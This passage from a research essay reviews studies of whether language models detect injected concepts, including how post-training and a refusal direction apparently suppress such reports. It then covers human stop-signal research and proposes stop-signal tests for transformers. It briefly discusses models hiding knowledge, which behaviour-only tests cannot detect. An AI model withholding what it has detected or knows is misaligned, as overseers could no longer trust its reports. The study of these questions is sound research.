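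In a made-up example, the gates favour "No" by 4 logits and the rest of the model favours "Yes" by 1. "No" leads by 3, which is the correct answer when no concept has been injected. If an injected concept activates enough evidence carriers to cut the gates' contribution to 0.5, "Yes" leads by 0.5, although nothing has raised the score for "Yes". Direct logit attribution would therefore miss the evidence carriers. Familiar names switch off the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a similar way.

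Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the main gates to their activity without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought on up to 25.1% of trials. Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the most important gate's activity, but ablating the features that most favoured "Yes" made little difference.

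The same gate stayed more active for concepts that the model usually missed. Many misses may therefore happen because the evidence is too weak to switch off the default, rather than because the last layers suppress a "yes" that the model has already computed.

### What post-training creates and holds back

Gemma's base model, the version before any chat training, could not detect injections reliably. It reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. The main gate also responded much less to injections in this version, so post-training seems to develop the mechanism and not just reveal it.

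The researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published snapshots from each stage of training, to look for the stage that produces the ability to detect injections. After training on example replies, the model claimed detection 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. After DPO, the model claimed detection 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one, and false positives were close to zero. In separate experiments, training on randomly mixed-up pairs removed the benefit, while almost any subject matter worked, including code and mathematics. Nobody knows why this kind of training produces the ability.

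Post-training also seems to suppress these reports. When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, which makes chat models decline requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. They used a weaker injection for this test because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Ablation also improved detection in four other models, though only slightly in OLMo. Ablating random directions generally did not help.

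The ablation may mostly have changed how readily the model answers "yes". After the ablation, d′ is about 1.8. Before it, d′ can't be calculated because the observed false positive rate was zero, which makes d′ infinite. But if the true rate was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.85. The model may therefore have distinguished injection from no injection just as well before the ablation, but reported it less readily. We would expect this if refusal training suppresses the report and leaves the detection intact.

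Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers trained the models to affirm having internal states, or something that works like them, most detected more injections with few false positives. Training Gemma and the others to write more emotionally mainly produced more false positives. Adding one trained vector to Gemma's MLP output raised detection by 74.7 points on concepts not used in training, with no false positives. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

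The refusal direction and the gates are separate influences. After the refusal direction was ablated, the main gate still responded to injections as usual. Removing one influence to recover a hidden report may therefore leave the other in place.

### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected may have detected only that something was unusual. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more of their wrong guesses to resemble it.

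When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less for injections from the middle layers onwards. Correct guesses also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect that something is unusual, and that continued steering then sometimes pushes them to mention the right word.

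The model's choice in the list test in *Latent Introspection* therefore shows only that information about the concept was still present, not that the model recognised it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Some "yes" answers don't reflect detection. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered models a transcript about another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript didn't indicate the answer, yet with many injection layers the models said "yes" about as often as they did about themselves. In one setting, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it could feel hands and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the result in that setting.

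In small models, a general bias toward answering "yes" may explain all of the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injection in Llama-3.1-8B raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by almost the same amount for the detection question as for factual questions whose answer was "no". In one setting, the increases were 3.19 and 3.22 logits. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models and notes that larger ones may not have it.

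However, a general push towards "yes" can't help a model identify where an injection occurred. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the same small model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It succeeded only when they injected the concept in the first few layers.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish an injection from a prompt written to make them talk about a certain word. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, they could not do so reliably, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report depends on that change through an internal route and does not just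 translate it directly into an answer. For suppression, the label matters less than whether the model had reached the right answer. A general anomaly detector would be enough for that, provided it favours "yes" only when a concept has been injected.

### Why might "yes" fade?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggested three reasons for the late drop but tested none of them. Post-training may teach models not to claim unusual abilities. Models may also learn from their original training text that AI assistants don't introspect, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no". The results from Gemma favour the first explanation, but they come from a different model and don't specifically concern a drop in the last layers.

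The gates may cause this fading, but their depth in the network fits only partly. Gemma's most important gate is in layer 45 of 62, about 73% of the way through. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, "yes" only begins to appear about 75% of the way through and fades after about 95%. Gemma also has gates closer to its output, but no one has shown that Qwen has similar ones.

The drop might also come from the logit lens, if an injection makes it show "yes" in late layers regardless of the question. Lederman and Mahowald provide evidence against this. On trials where their models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. When they asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", injection tended to lower the ratio.

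Calibration can't be the whole explanation either, since entropy neurons could not turn a leading "yes" into a "no".

Another possibility is that the injected signal wears off. Hahami and colleagues found that the residual stream gradually returns to its normal course after an injection in Llama-3.1-8B. This could explain why some injections never produce a "yes", but it fits the drop in Qwen poorly, because "yes" grew stronger there for many layers after the injection and then faded within two or three.

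Lindsey suggests that "aquariums" may have faded by the final layer in the copying task because a confident prediction of the next word outweighed everything else. "Aquariums" was not a sensible next word there, whereas "yes" was one of the two expected answers in Qwen, so we would still need to explain why "no" outweighed it.

A state can also go unreported because the parts of the model that produce the report don't use it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a possible case. An injected "pain" state changed models' behaviour, and researchers could still decode it where the answer formed. The models reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, although a model could learn through training to name it without error.

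The evidence for suppression is stronger in Qwen because the logit lens shows the answer itself, not just information from which a probe could decode it. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not identify the components behind the drop or intervene on them. If those components suppress a correct report, removing their effect should increase "yes" answers much more with an injection than without one. If "yes" answers increase equally in both cases, the components may only control how readily the model answers "yes".

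## The stop-signal task and prefrontal inhibition

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study how people stop an action, because a successful stop leaves no response to observe. Their standard method is the stop-signal task, in which participants see an arrow and press the matching left or right key as quickly as they can. On a minority of trials, a stop signal (a tone or a second image) follows the arrow after a varying delay, and participants must hold back the response. They usually succeed when the signal comes soon after the arrow and fail when it comes just before they would have pressed the key.

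Between these extremes, the failure rate depends partly on how long a person needs to cancel a response. Nobody can observe this time directly, but *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) explains how to estimate it. Researchers call the estimate the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT.

### A race between going and stopping

In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan described the task as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process, and the signal starts a "stop" process. The person presses the key only if the go process finishes first.

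In the simplest version of the model, the stop process always takes the same time. It starts after the delay D, so it finishes at D + SSRT, counting from the arrow. Any response that would have come later than this never happens. The failure rate is therefore the share of responses that are fast enough to escape:

failure rate = F(D + SSRT)

F(t) is the share of responses on trials without a stop signal that take less than time t. Researchers set D and measure F and the failure rate, so SSRT is the only unknown.

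Suppose the delay is 250 ms and people fail to stop on 40% of trials. According to the model, the responses they failed to stop were the fastest 40%. If the 40th percentile of ordinary response times is 470 ms, the stop process must have finished 470 ms after the arrow. It started at 250 ms, so SSRT is 220 ms.

The table extends this example to other delays, on the assumption that ordinary response times follow a bell curve with an average of 495 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms.

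| Delay | Stop process finishes | Failures to stop | Average time of failed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 370 ms | 11% | 322 ms |
| 250 ms | 470 ms | 40% | 399 ms |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 77% | 456 ms |

At every delay, responses on failed stop trials are faster on average than the ordinary 495 ms, because the stop process cancels the slow responses. They become slower as the delay grows, because more of the slow responses finish before they can be cancelled. Researchers can check both predictions against real data.

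The failure rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone can stop, because it also depends on how fast they ordinarily respond. A person whose ordinary responses were all 50 ms slower would fail on only 23% of trials at a delay of 250 ms, even with the same SSRT.

Participants can stop more often if they wait to see whether a signal comes. To discourage waiting, Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A Consensus Guide to Capturing the Ability to Inhibit Actions…*, recommend giving the signal on only a quarter of trials. They also recommend adjusting the delay before the signal, typically by adding 50 ms after each successful stop and subtracting 50 ms after each failure, so that the failure rate settles near 50%. If a participant completes 200 ordinary trials and fails on 45% of stop trials, researchers estimate the time needed to stop by subtracting the average delay from the 90th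 fastest ordinary response time. They need at least 50 stop trials to compare groups, and often more to measure one person reliably.

Real stopping times vary from trial to trial. The complete model allows for this:

failure rate = ∫ f(t) · [1 − G(t − D)] dt

Here f(t) describes how common each go time is, and G(t − D) is the probability that the stop process has finished by time t. The integral adds up the chance that the stop process is still running at each go time, weighted by how common that time is. Variation in stop times explains why the simple method gives shorter estimates of SSRT at longer delays. When the signal comes late, only unusually quick stop processes can finish before the go process.

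### When the race is not independent

The calculation uses ordinary trials to estimate what would have happened on stop trials. This is valid only if the signal does not change how long the go process takes. The model also assumes that the durations of the go and stop processes are unrelated on any given trial. A lapse of attention that slowed both would violate this assumption.

Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating SSRT if a person's failed stops are slower on average than their ordinary responses. Passing this basic test does not prove independence, however. Matzke and colleagues note that even a closer comparison, between observed failed-stop times and those the model predicts, can easily miss a correlation between going and stopping.

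Simple stopping usually fits the model well. In one experiment, six people chose among two, four or six responses. More choices slowed the go process but not the stop process, so the two did not seem to compete for mental resources.

The model does worse when people must stop for one signal and ignore another. Failed stops are then sometimes slower than ordinary responses, which violates the model. In *Evidence for Capacity Sharing When Stopping* (2015), Verbruggen and Logan varied how consistently each signal meant "stop". The violations were larger when the meaning kept changing, which suggests that working out what a signal means takes resources away from the response already under way. SSRT is unreliable in these cases, even though the participants are plainly stopping.

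### How neurons stop an eye movement

The race model describes when people stop but not how the stop process prevents a response. Much of the evidence on how it does so comes from monkeys that learned to look at a target unless a stop signal appeared. Two brain areas that control gaze, the frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus, contain movement neurons, whose activity rises to a threshold before the eyes move. When a monkey cancels the movement, this activity stops rising before it reaches the threshold. Other neurons, called fixation neurons, keep the gaze still.

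Movement and fixation neurons inhibit each other, yet the monkeys' behaviour looks like a race between independent processes. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, resolved this paradox with a model that has one go unit and one stop unit. At each step, the go unit changes by

change in go activity = input − leak × go activity − β × stop activity + noise

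The leak keeps activity from growing without limit, and β sets how strongly the stop unit inhibits the go unit. A matching equation describes the stop unit. According to the review *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, this model reproduced both behaviour and neural activity only if the inhibition was late and strong.

In this model, the stop and go units therefore hardly affect each other for most of the time after the signal, until the stop unit interrupts the go unit in a brief final stage. This is why the independent race can estimate stopping time well even though the neurons interact. It also means that SSRT is mostly the time needed to register the signal and prepare to stop, with the inhibition itself taking up only a little of it.

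Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0* that the stop process instead blocks the go unit's input. Similarly, a language model can lower a word's score by switching off a neuron that would have raised it. In a made-up example, the go unit gains 10 at each step, needs 100 to trigger a movement, and has reached 60 when the stop process takes effect.

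| Model | Effect of the stop process | Go activity over the next two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive race | Subtracts 40 at each step | 60 → 30 → 0 |
| Blocked input, no leak | Sets the input to 0 | 60 → 60 → 60 |
| Blocked input, 10% leak | Sets the input to 0 | 60 → 54 → 49 |

The monkey keeps its eyes still in all three cases, so researchers need neural recordings to tell the models apart. In a first comparison, both kinds of model explained the behaviour equally well, but the interactive model predicted a steeper fall in go activity than the recordings showed. Logan and colleagues then extended the models to include the start of each trial, when the fixation unit is fully active. The extended models predicted the neural activity equally well, but the blocked-input models explained the behaviour better.

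They concluded that the fixation neurons are probably not the stop process itself. A process elsewhere in the brain may shift the balance between moving and holding still. Looking for inhibition by searching for cells that become active as a response fades can therefore mislead, because such cells may take part in holding still without being the source of the decision to stop.

### From frontal cortex to the basal ganglia

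Many researchers think that, for stopping in general, the frontal cortex sends the command and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, carry it out. In network models of this circuit, the output of the basal ganglia constantly inhibits the pathways that produce movements. An action starts when one part of the basal ganglia reduces this inhibition for that action. To stop it, the frontal cortex excites another part, the subthalamic nucleus, which raises the inhibition again.

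Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action begins once the inhibition on it falls below 4. The inhibition starts at 10, and the go process has lowered it to 5 when the stop signal arrives. If the subthalamic nucleus then adds 6, the inhibition rises to 11 and the action doesn't begin. If the stop signal arrives slightly later, when the inhibition has fallen to 3, the action has already begun.

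The subthalamic nucleus seems to act on many actions at once, so under this model, stopping one hand should briefly affect the rest of the body. Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* with 17 people who responded with the left hand. They applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the right forearm and measured how strongly the forearm muscle twitched. On successful stops, the twitches weakened from about 140 ms after the stop signal, although the task did not involve the right arm.

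### A response that the behaviour does not show

Jana and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the muscles that press the keys. On about half of successful stops, the muscle had begun to contract but relaxed without producing a key press. Someone who recorded only key presses would have missed that a response had begun.

These small contractions grew larger when the stop signal came later, which suggests that they were cancelled responses rather than weak ones. A later signal would give a response more time to build up before the stop process cut it off, but a weak response should not grow with the delay.

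The time when muscle activity starts to fall is a direct measure of stopping on a single trial. Across 42 people, the fall began an average of 147 ms after the stop signal, 60 ms earlier than the average SSRT of 207 ms. It also tended to begin later in people with longer SSRTs (correlation 0.62).

Jana and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the delay between muscle activity and a key press. Once the muscle has contracted enough, the finger will press the key whatever the brain does next. When the researchers recalculated SSRT from the start of muscle activity and counted the partial contractions as failed stops, it fell to 157 ms, which was not significantly different from the time measured at the muscle.

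In other experiments, they used electrodes on the scalp to detect bursts of beta activity, a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second. Together, the experiments suggest this sequence:

| Time after the stop signal | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 ms | Beta activity increases over the right frontal cortex |
| About 140 ms | Muscles throughout the body become harder to activate |
| About 160 ms | Activity in the responding muscle begins to fall |
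| About 220 ms | SSRT |

The order fits the idea that the frontal cortex starts the process, though timing alone can't prove that the beta activity causes the stop. Timing does rule out some other candidates, such as brain activity that first appears 200 ms after the stop signal. That activity precedes SSRT but starts too late to have cancelled the muscle's response.

Raud, Thunberg and colleagues (2022), in *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping*, treat muscle recordings as a complement to SSRT rather than a replacement. Only some successful stops produce a partial contraction, so the recordings can't time stops that occur before any muscle activity. But they avoid some of SSRT's assumptions. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (2026) points out that they also remove mechanical influences such as button stiffness.

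### How much of SSRT is inhibition?

Like mechanical delays, transmission delays add to SSRT but have little to do with inhibition. The signal has to travel from the eye to the areas that control the response, and a command has to travel from there to the muscle. Researchers can estimate these delays by comparing failed stops with ordinary responses. Very fast responses are equally common in both, because the signal came too late to affect them. The shortest time in which the signal can have any effect is the time from the signal until responses become less common than on ordinary trials.

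In a 2026 experiment, this minimum averaged 192 ms for key presses, while SSRT averaged 266 ms. The minimum explained 40% of the variation in SSRT between people. For eye movements, which start more quickly, the minimum was 60 ms out of an SSRT of 174 ms and explained 7% of the variation.

Differences in delay can therefore look like differences in inhibition. In one comparison, SSRT was 29 ms longer for a dim stop signal than for a bright one. Subtracting the minimum delay reduced the difference to 11 ms. In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment on alcohol, drinking lengthened the visual and motor delays by about as much as it lengthened SSRT. The participants may have become slower to see and move rather than worse at inhibiting.

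This matters for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because people with the disorder typically have longer SSRTs. The difference may still come from inhibition, but SSRT alone cannot show that.

The 2026 experiment also included signals that participants had to ignore. These began to interfere with responses as early as the stop signals did, and the two effects differed only later. The earliest part of stopping may therefore be an automatic reaction to any sudden event, occurring before the brain uses the signal's meaning.

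### When the stop process never starts

The race model also assumes that the stop process starts on every stop trial. If a person's attention has wandered, it may not start at all. Researchers call this a trigger failure. If q is the share of stop trials on which it happens, then

failure rate = q + (1 − q) × F(D + SSRT)

In the earlier example, SSRT was 220 ms and people failed on 40% of trials at a delay of 250 ms. If the stop process also failed to start on 16% of trials, the total failure rate would be 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.40, or about 50%. The usual method would subtract the 250 ms delay from the 50th percentile of ordinary responses, 495 ms, to estimate SSRT at 245 ms. People would seem 25 ms slower to stop, even though the stop process was just as fast when it ran.

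To detect trigger failures, researchers can show the stop signal at the same time as the arrow. With an SSRT of 220 ms, almost no response would be fast enough to occur before the stop process finished, so in nearly every failure the stop process must never have started. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend analysing these trials separately. Researchers can also fit a model to the full range of response times to estimate trigger failures along with SSRT.

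### The right prefrontal cortex

In 2003, Adam Aron and colleagues found that patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front and side of the brain, tended to have a longer SSRT. This became the main evidence for the theory that the region acts as a brake on responses. But trigger failures also lengthen SSRT, so the patients might have failed to start the stop process rather than run it slowly.

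Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022), in *Right Inferior Frontal Gyrus Damage Is Associated with Impaired Initiation of Inhibitory Control…*, repeated the comparison with a model that separates the two. They tested 16 patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, 16 with damage elsewhere, and 32 healthy people of similar age.

| Group | Trigger failures | SSRT from the model |
|---|---|---|
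| Right inferior frontal damage | 16% | 268 ms |
| Healthy people matched to them | 3% | 232 ms |
| Damage elsewhere | 2% | 244 ms |
| Healthy people matched to them | 4% | 225 ms |

The usual method gave an SSRT of 307 ms for the patients with right inferior frontal damage, 39 ms more than the model's estimate. Trigger failures had therefore made their stopping look slower than it was. Their SSRT still seemed somewhat longer than healthy people's, but the uncertainty was large, and the shape of the difference suggested slower processing of the signal rather than weaker inhibition.

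Brain recordings supported this interpretation. In the matched healthy group, beta bursts over the frontal cortex were more frequent on successful stops than on ordinary trials, but the patients showed no such increase. Their overall rate of bursts was similar to that of healthy people, so the damage had not made the bursts harder to record. When the patients did have a frontal burst, the usual increase in beta activity over the movement areas followed. Choo and colleagues conclude that the patients could still carry out the stop once it had started.

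Jana and colleagues found that healthy people with more trigger failures also tended to cancel their muscle activity later (correlation 0.57). Starting a stop and carrying it out may therefore be less separate than the patients' results suggest.

A trigger failure can also have several causes. The person may not notice the signal, may notice it but not take it as an instruction to stop, or may understand it but not send a command to the basal ganglia. In the last case, the right inferior frontal gyrus could still be the region that starts the stopping process, even though the process itself is carried out elsewhere. Researchers could ask patients to press a second key whenever they notice the signal. If patients reliably reported the signal but still had trigger failures, inattention would be a poor explanation.

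Kitty Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Basis of Cognitive Control over Movement Inhibition*, separated the signal's meaning from the act of stopping by making context determine whether a signal meant stop or continue. Brain scans linked different parts of the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the inferior frontal gyrus, to the signal's meaning and to the intention to stop. Activity in the frontal eye fields depended on whether the participant actually stopped the eye movement. Recordings from one monkey supported this division. The prefrontal region may therefore do more than detect a signal, but the movement may be cancelled elsewhere.

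Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*, combined muscle recordings with measurements of frontal activity. They compared stop signals with signals participants had to ignore, since both attract attention. This is a better control than trials with no signal. But if a signal to be ignored also causes some automatic inhibition, the comparison will remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

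Current evidence suggests that damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus mainly makes people less likely to start the stopping process. There is much weaker evidence that it impairs inhibition once that process has started. The longer stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) in the original finding could result from either.

### Stopping a memory

Logan and Cowan intended their theory to cover thoughts as well as actions. The psychologist MacLeod urges caution about such extensions. Neurons inhibit one another and people cancel actions, but MacLeod thinks the relation between different kinds of inhibition still has to be established.

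Michael Anderson and Collin Green reported the best-known experiments on stopping a memory in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories by Executive Control* (2001). In their think/no-think task, participants first learned pairs of words such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then repeatedly saw the first word of some pairs and, depending on the pair, had to either recall the second word or keep it out of mind. Finally, the researchers tested their memory of every pair, including those left out of the middle phase.

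Participants recalled fewer of the words they had kept out of mind than of the words they had neither practiced recalling nor tried to avoid. The difference grew the more times they had avoided a word. It remained when they had an incentive to answer correctly, so unwillingness to report the words is unlikely to explain it.

Participants might still have learned to think of something else when they saw "ordeal". That would make "ordeal" a worse cue for "roach" but leave the memory of the word intact. To test this, Anderson and Green used new cues, such as the category "insect" with the letter "r". Recall was lower with these cues too, which suggests that the word itself had become harder to retrieve.

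Pierre Gagnepain and colleagues (2014), in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unconscious Influence via Targeted Cortical Inhibition*, found that suppressing a memory affects more than deliberate recall. Seeing an object usually makes it easier to recognise later in a blurred or noisy picture, but this benefit was smaller for objects that participants had kept out of mind. The picture task did not require them to recall anything, so a block on reporting memories can't easily explain the result.

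John Bulevich and colleagues (2006) failed to find the effect in three experiments, reported in *Failures to Find Suppression of Episodic Memories in the Think/No-Think Paradigm*. The effect may depend on how participants follow the instruction, since no one can directly observe whether they kept a word out of mind.

Brain scans offer some evidence that one mechanism inhibits both movements and memories. When people keep a memory out of mind, activity increases in parts of the right prefrontal cortex that are also active when they stop an action, and decreases in the hippocampus, which is needed for recalling events. But if part of the prefrontal activity reflects recognising an instruction to stop, as in the action task, the overlap would not prove that the mechanism is shared.

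The results with new cues and noisy pictures are better explained by a weakened memory than by a failure to express it. The memory may not be erased, though, because a word could be harder to reach from every cue the researchers tried and still leave a trace that another cue would reach. As with unlearning in language models, researchers could test for such a trace by checking whether people relearn an avoided word faster than they learn a comparable new one.

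## Stop-signal tests for language models

Researchers could adapt the stop-signal task to language models, whose internal states they can record and change at every step. Existing tests of inhibition in these models mainly measure behaviour. No published study seems to have applied the task to a transformer's internal states, although *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) cites Logan and Cowan's theory. The two designs here, a depth test and a token test, are therefore proposals, and their predictions may be wrong.

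### What behavioural tests have found

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychology tasks. In the go/no-go task, the model had to answer "PRESS" to one colour word and "WITHHOLD" to the others. On average, the models wrongly answered "PRESS" on 25.4% of no-go trials, compared with 21.4% for people pressing a key. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never made this mistake.

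However, "WITHHOLD" is itself a reply, and the models had no time limit, so a model can do the task by classifying each word without cancelling a response. The go/no-go task also gives its signal at the start, whereas a stop signal arrives when a response is under way.

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink and must name the ink, even when the word names a different colour. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written label. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and label matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The nine largest models showed slightly more interference than people, but the difference could have been due to chance.

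Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan used images of coloured words instead. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the ink colour correctly 91% of the time in lists of five mismatched words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. Some later models, including GPT-5, gave similar results.

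*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that accuracy was nearly perfect when the images showed coloured strings of the letter X, so length alone can't explain the errors. Patel thinks a transformer's attention puts only a "soft constraint" on reading the word. That may be right, but a model that writes the printed word could have represented the ink colour and failed to select it, or it could have lost track of the colour. A probe for the ink colour could help distinguish these cases.

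A model may also fail because it misunderstands the task. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to respond to the central letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. Accuracy was only about 40–60% when the neighbours called for a different response. The researchers point out that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre.

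*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop an analysis when its prerequisites have failed. When the instructions explicitly allowed stopping, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on cases where it should stop rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on cases where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. If every error was a wrong choice between stopping and continuing, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.2. The model became better at telling the two kinds of case apart and also more likely to stop. The same permission barely helped DeepSeek-v4-pro. Stating the rules for stopping raised its accuracy on cases where it should stop by 25 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on the others, so part of its problem may have been recognising when to stop.

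These tests mostly measure whether a model suppresses a wrong response too weakly. To hide knowledge, a model would have to suppress a right answer too strongly, and a test that records only the reply can't show whether the model did this or didn't know the answer.

### Layers and tokens instead of milliseconds

In a forward pass, every token goes through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, and the model produces its output only after the last one. An answer can't come out early, as a key press can, so it gets past suppression only if its score rises too high for the remaining layers to bring down.

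The order of events is also fixed. If the heads that read an instruction are in layer 15, the instruction can't act through them in layer 20, however slowly the answer develops. The same prompt gives practically the same logits each time, so a failure rate has to come from variation between prompts, not between repeated trials. Prompts that strongly evoke an answer may weaken the effect of an instruction, which would violate the race model's assumption that going and stopping are independent.

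Two quantities can nevertheless stand in for time: how many layers a token has passed through, and how many tokens the model has written.

| Stop-signal task | Depth test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| Response builds up after the arrow | The answer's logit rises through the layers | The text approaches the answer |
| Delay before the stop signal | Layers completed before the model can read the instruction to withhold | Tokens written before the cue |
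| Failed stop | The answer is still the top output | The model still writes the answer |
| SSRT | Layers the instruction needs to take effect | Tokens the cue needs to take effect |

Some evidence supports treating depth as time. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used the logit lens to measure "time to decision", the layer from which a model consistently prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. In 18 language models, this layer tended to come later when the wrong answer was tempting, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. Measures of how predictions changed across layers also improved predictions of human behaviour, including response times, over using the final output alone. These results make depth a useful measure of how an answer develops, but they don't show that each layer corresponds to a fixed amount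 of human processing time.

### The depth test

Researchers would first choose facts that the model states reliably, such as capital cities. Each question would come with one of two instructions, "You must not name it" or "You must now name it". These differ in one short word, so the two prompts should align token by token. The instructions leave out the answer because naming a forbidden word can make the model more likely to say it.

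The test would then have four steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the internal states at every layer and position.
2. Run the "now" prompt again up to a chosen layer. In later layers, let the attention heads at the answer position read the earlier positions from the "not" run.
3. Repeat this for each layer, and plot how often the answer still appears.
4. Find the last layer at which introducing the "not" states still stops the answer.

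The method leaves the residual stream at the answer position in place because, late in the network, that stream already contains the result of any suppression, and copying it would make late stopping look easy. Rana patched in the opposite direction, from runs without an instruction into runs where the model had obeyed one. Copying the whole state at the answer position had almost no effect up to layer 17. The effect was largest after the last layer, where the copied state simply reproduces the other run's output. Copying it there raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average.

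Two earlier methods are similar to the proposed one. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention to the instructions from a chosen layer onwards, to find the layer after which the model no longer needs them. The depth test instead makes an instruction available only from a chosen layer onwards.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) used prompts containing a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, and an instruction to either rely on it or ignore it. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction into a run with the other was enough to switch the answer between "London" and "Paris". When the instruction was to rely on the false statement, the false answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. An instruction can therefore act well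 before there is an answer to suppress, by affecting which answer the model retrieves.

### An invented example

The race model predicts that the answers whose logits rise earliest will escape. Whether this holds in a transformer depends on how stopping works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 32 layers, an answer needs a final logit above 10 to be the top output, and the stop instruction takes four layers to have an effect. Without the instruction, "Paris" and "Canberra" both reach a final logit of 15, but "Paris" rises earlier.

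The instruction might block further increases, leaving each logit at the value it had when the instruction took effect, or it might subtract 1 from each logit in every remaining layer. The table shows the final logits.

| Instruction available after layer | Takes effect after layer | "Paris", if increases are blocked | "Canberra", if increases are blocked | Either answer, if 1 is subtracted per layer |
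|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 24 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 28 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the instruction blocks further increases in an answer's logit, the model will still say "Paris" when the instruction comes after layer 16, but will say "Canberra" only when it comes after layer 24. If the instruction subtracts from the logit, the model will say either answer only when the instruction comes after layer 24, because only the final logit matters. Researchers should therefore compare answers whose final logits are similar but rise at different depths. If the model gives the answers that rise earlier more often despite the instruction, this would favour blocking. Neural recordings similarly helped researchers compare models of how monkeys stop an eye movement.

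A third possibility is that every answer escapes from the same layer onwards, however early its logit rose. The heads that read the instruction would then probably all be in earlier layers, and the result would show where these heads are, not how long stopping takes.

With many facts, researchers could also borrow the formula for SSRT:

failure rate = F(k + S)

Here k is the layer after which the instruction becomes available, S is the number of layers it needs, and F is the share of answers that have passed the winning score by a given layer in ordinary runs. If 40% of answers still appear when k is 16, and 40% ordinarily pass the winning score by layer 20, then S is 20 − 16 = 4. If other values of k gave very different estimates of S, the comparison with a race would not hold. The comparison would also be unreliable if the logit lens gave inaccurate readings of the middle layers.

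Rana's results suggest that many failures will not fit the race model. An instruction in the prompt is available from the first layer, so the forbidden word has no head start and should almost never appear in the output. Yet Qwen2.5-7B often gave it. Rana also compared words with similar initial probabilities. In runs without the instruction, the words that Qwen failed to withhold when instructed rose through the layers almost exactly like the ones it withheld, so an early rise does not explain these failures.

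The instruction barely lowered the word's probability in about a third of the failures, and raised it in others. These cases look more like trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts. Researchers should therefore begin with facts that the model reliably withholds when the instruction is present throughout.

### Stopping a model that has begun to write

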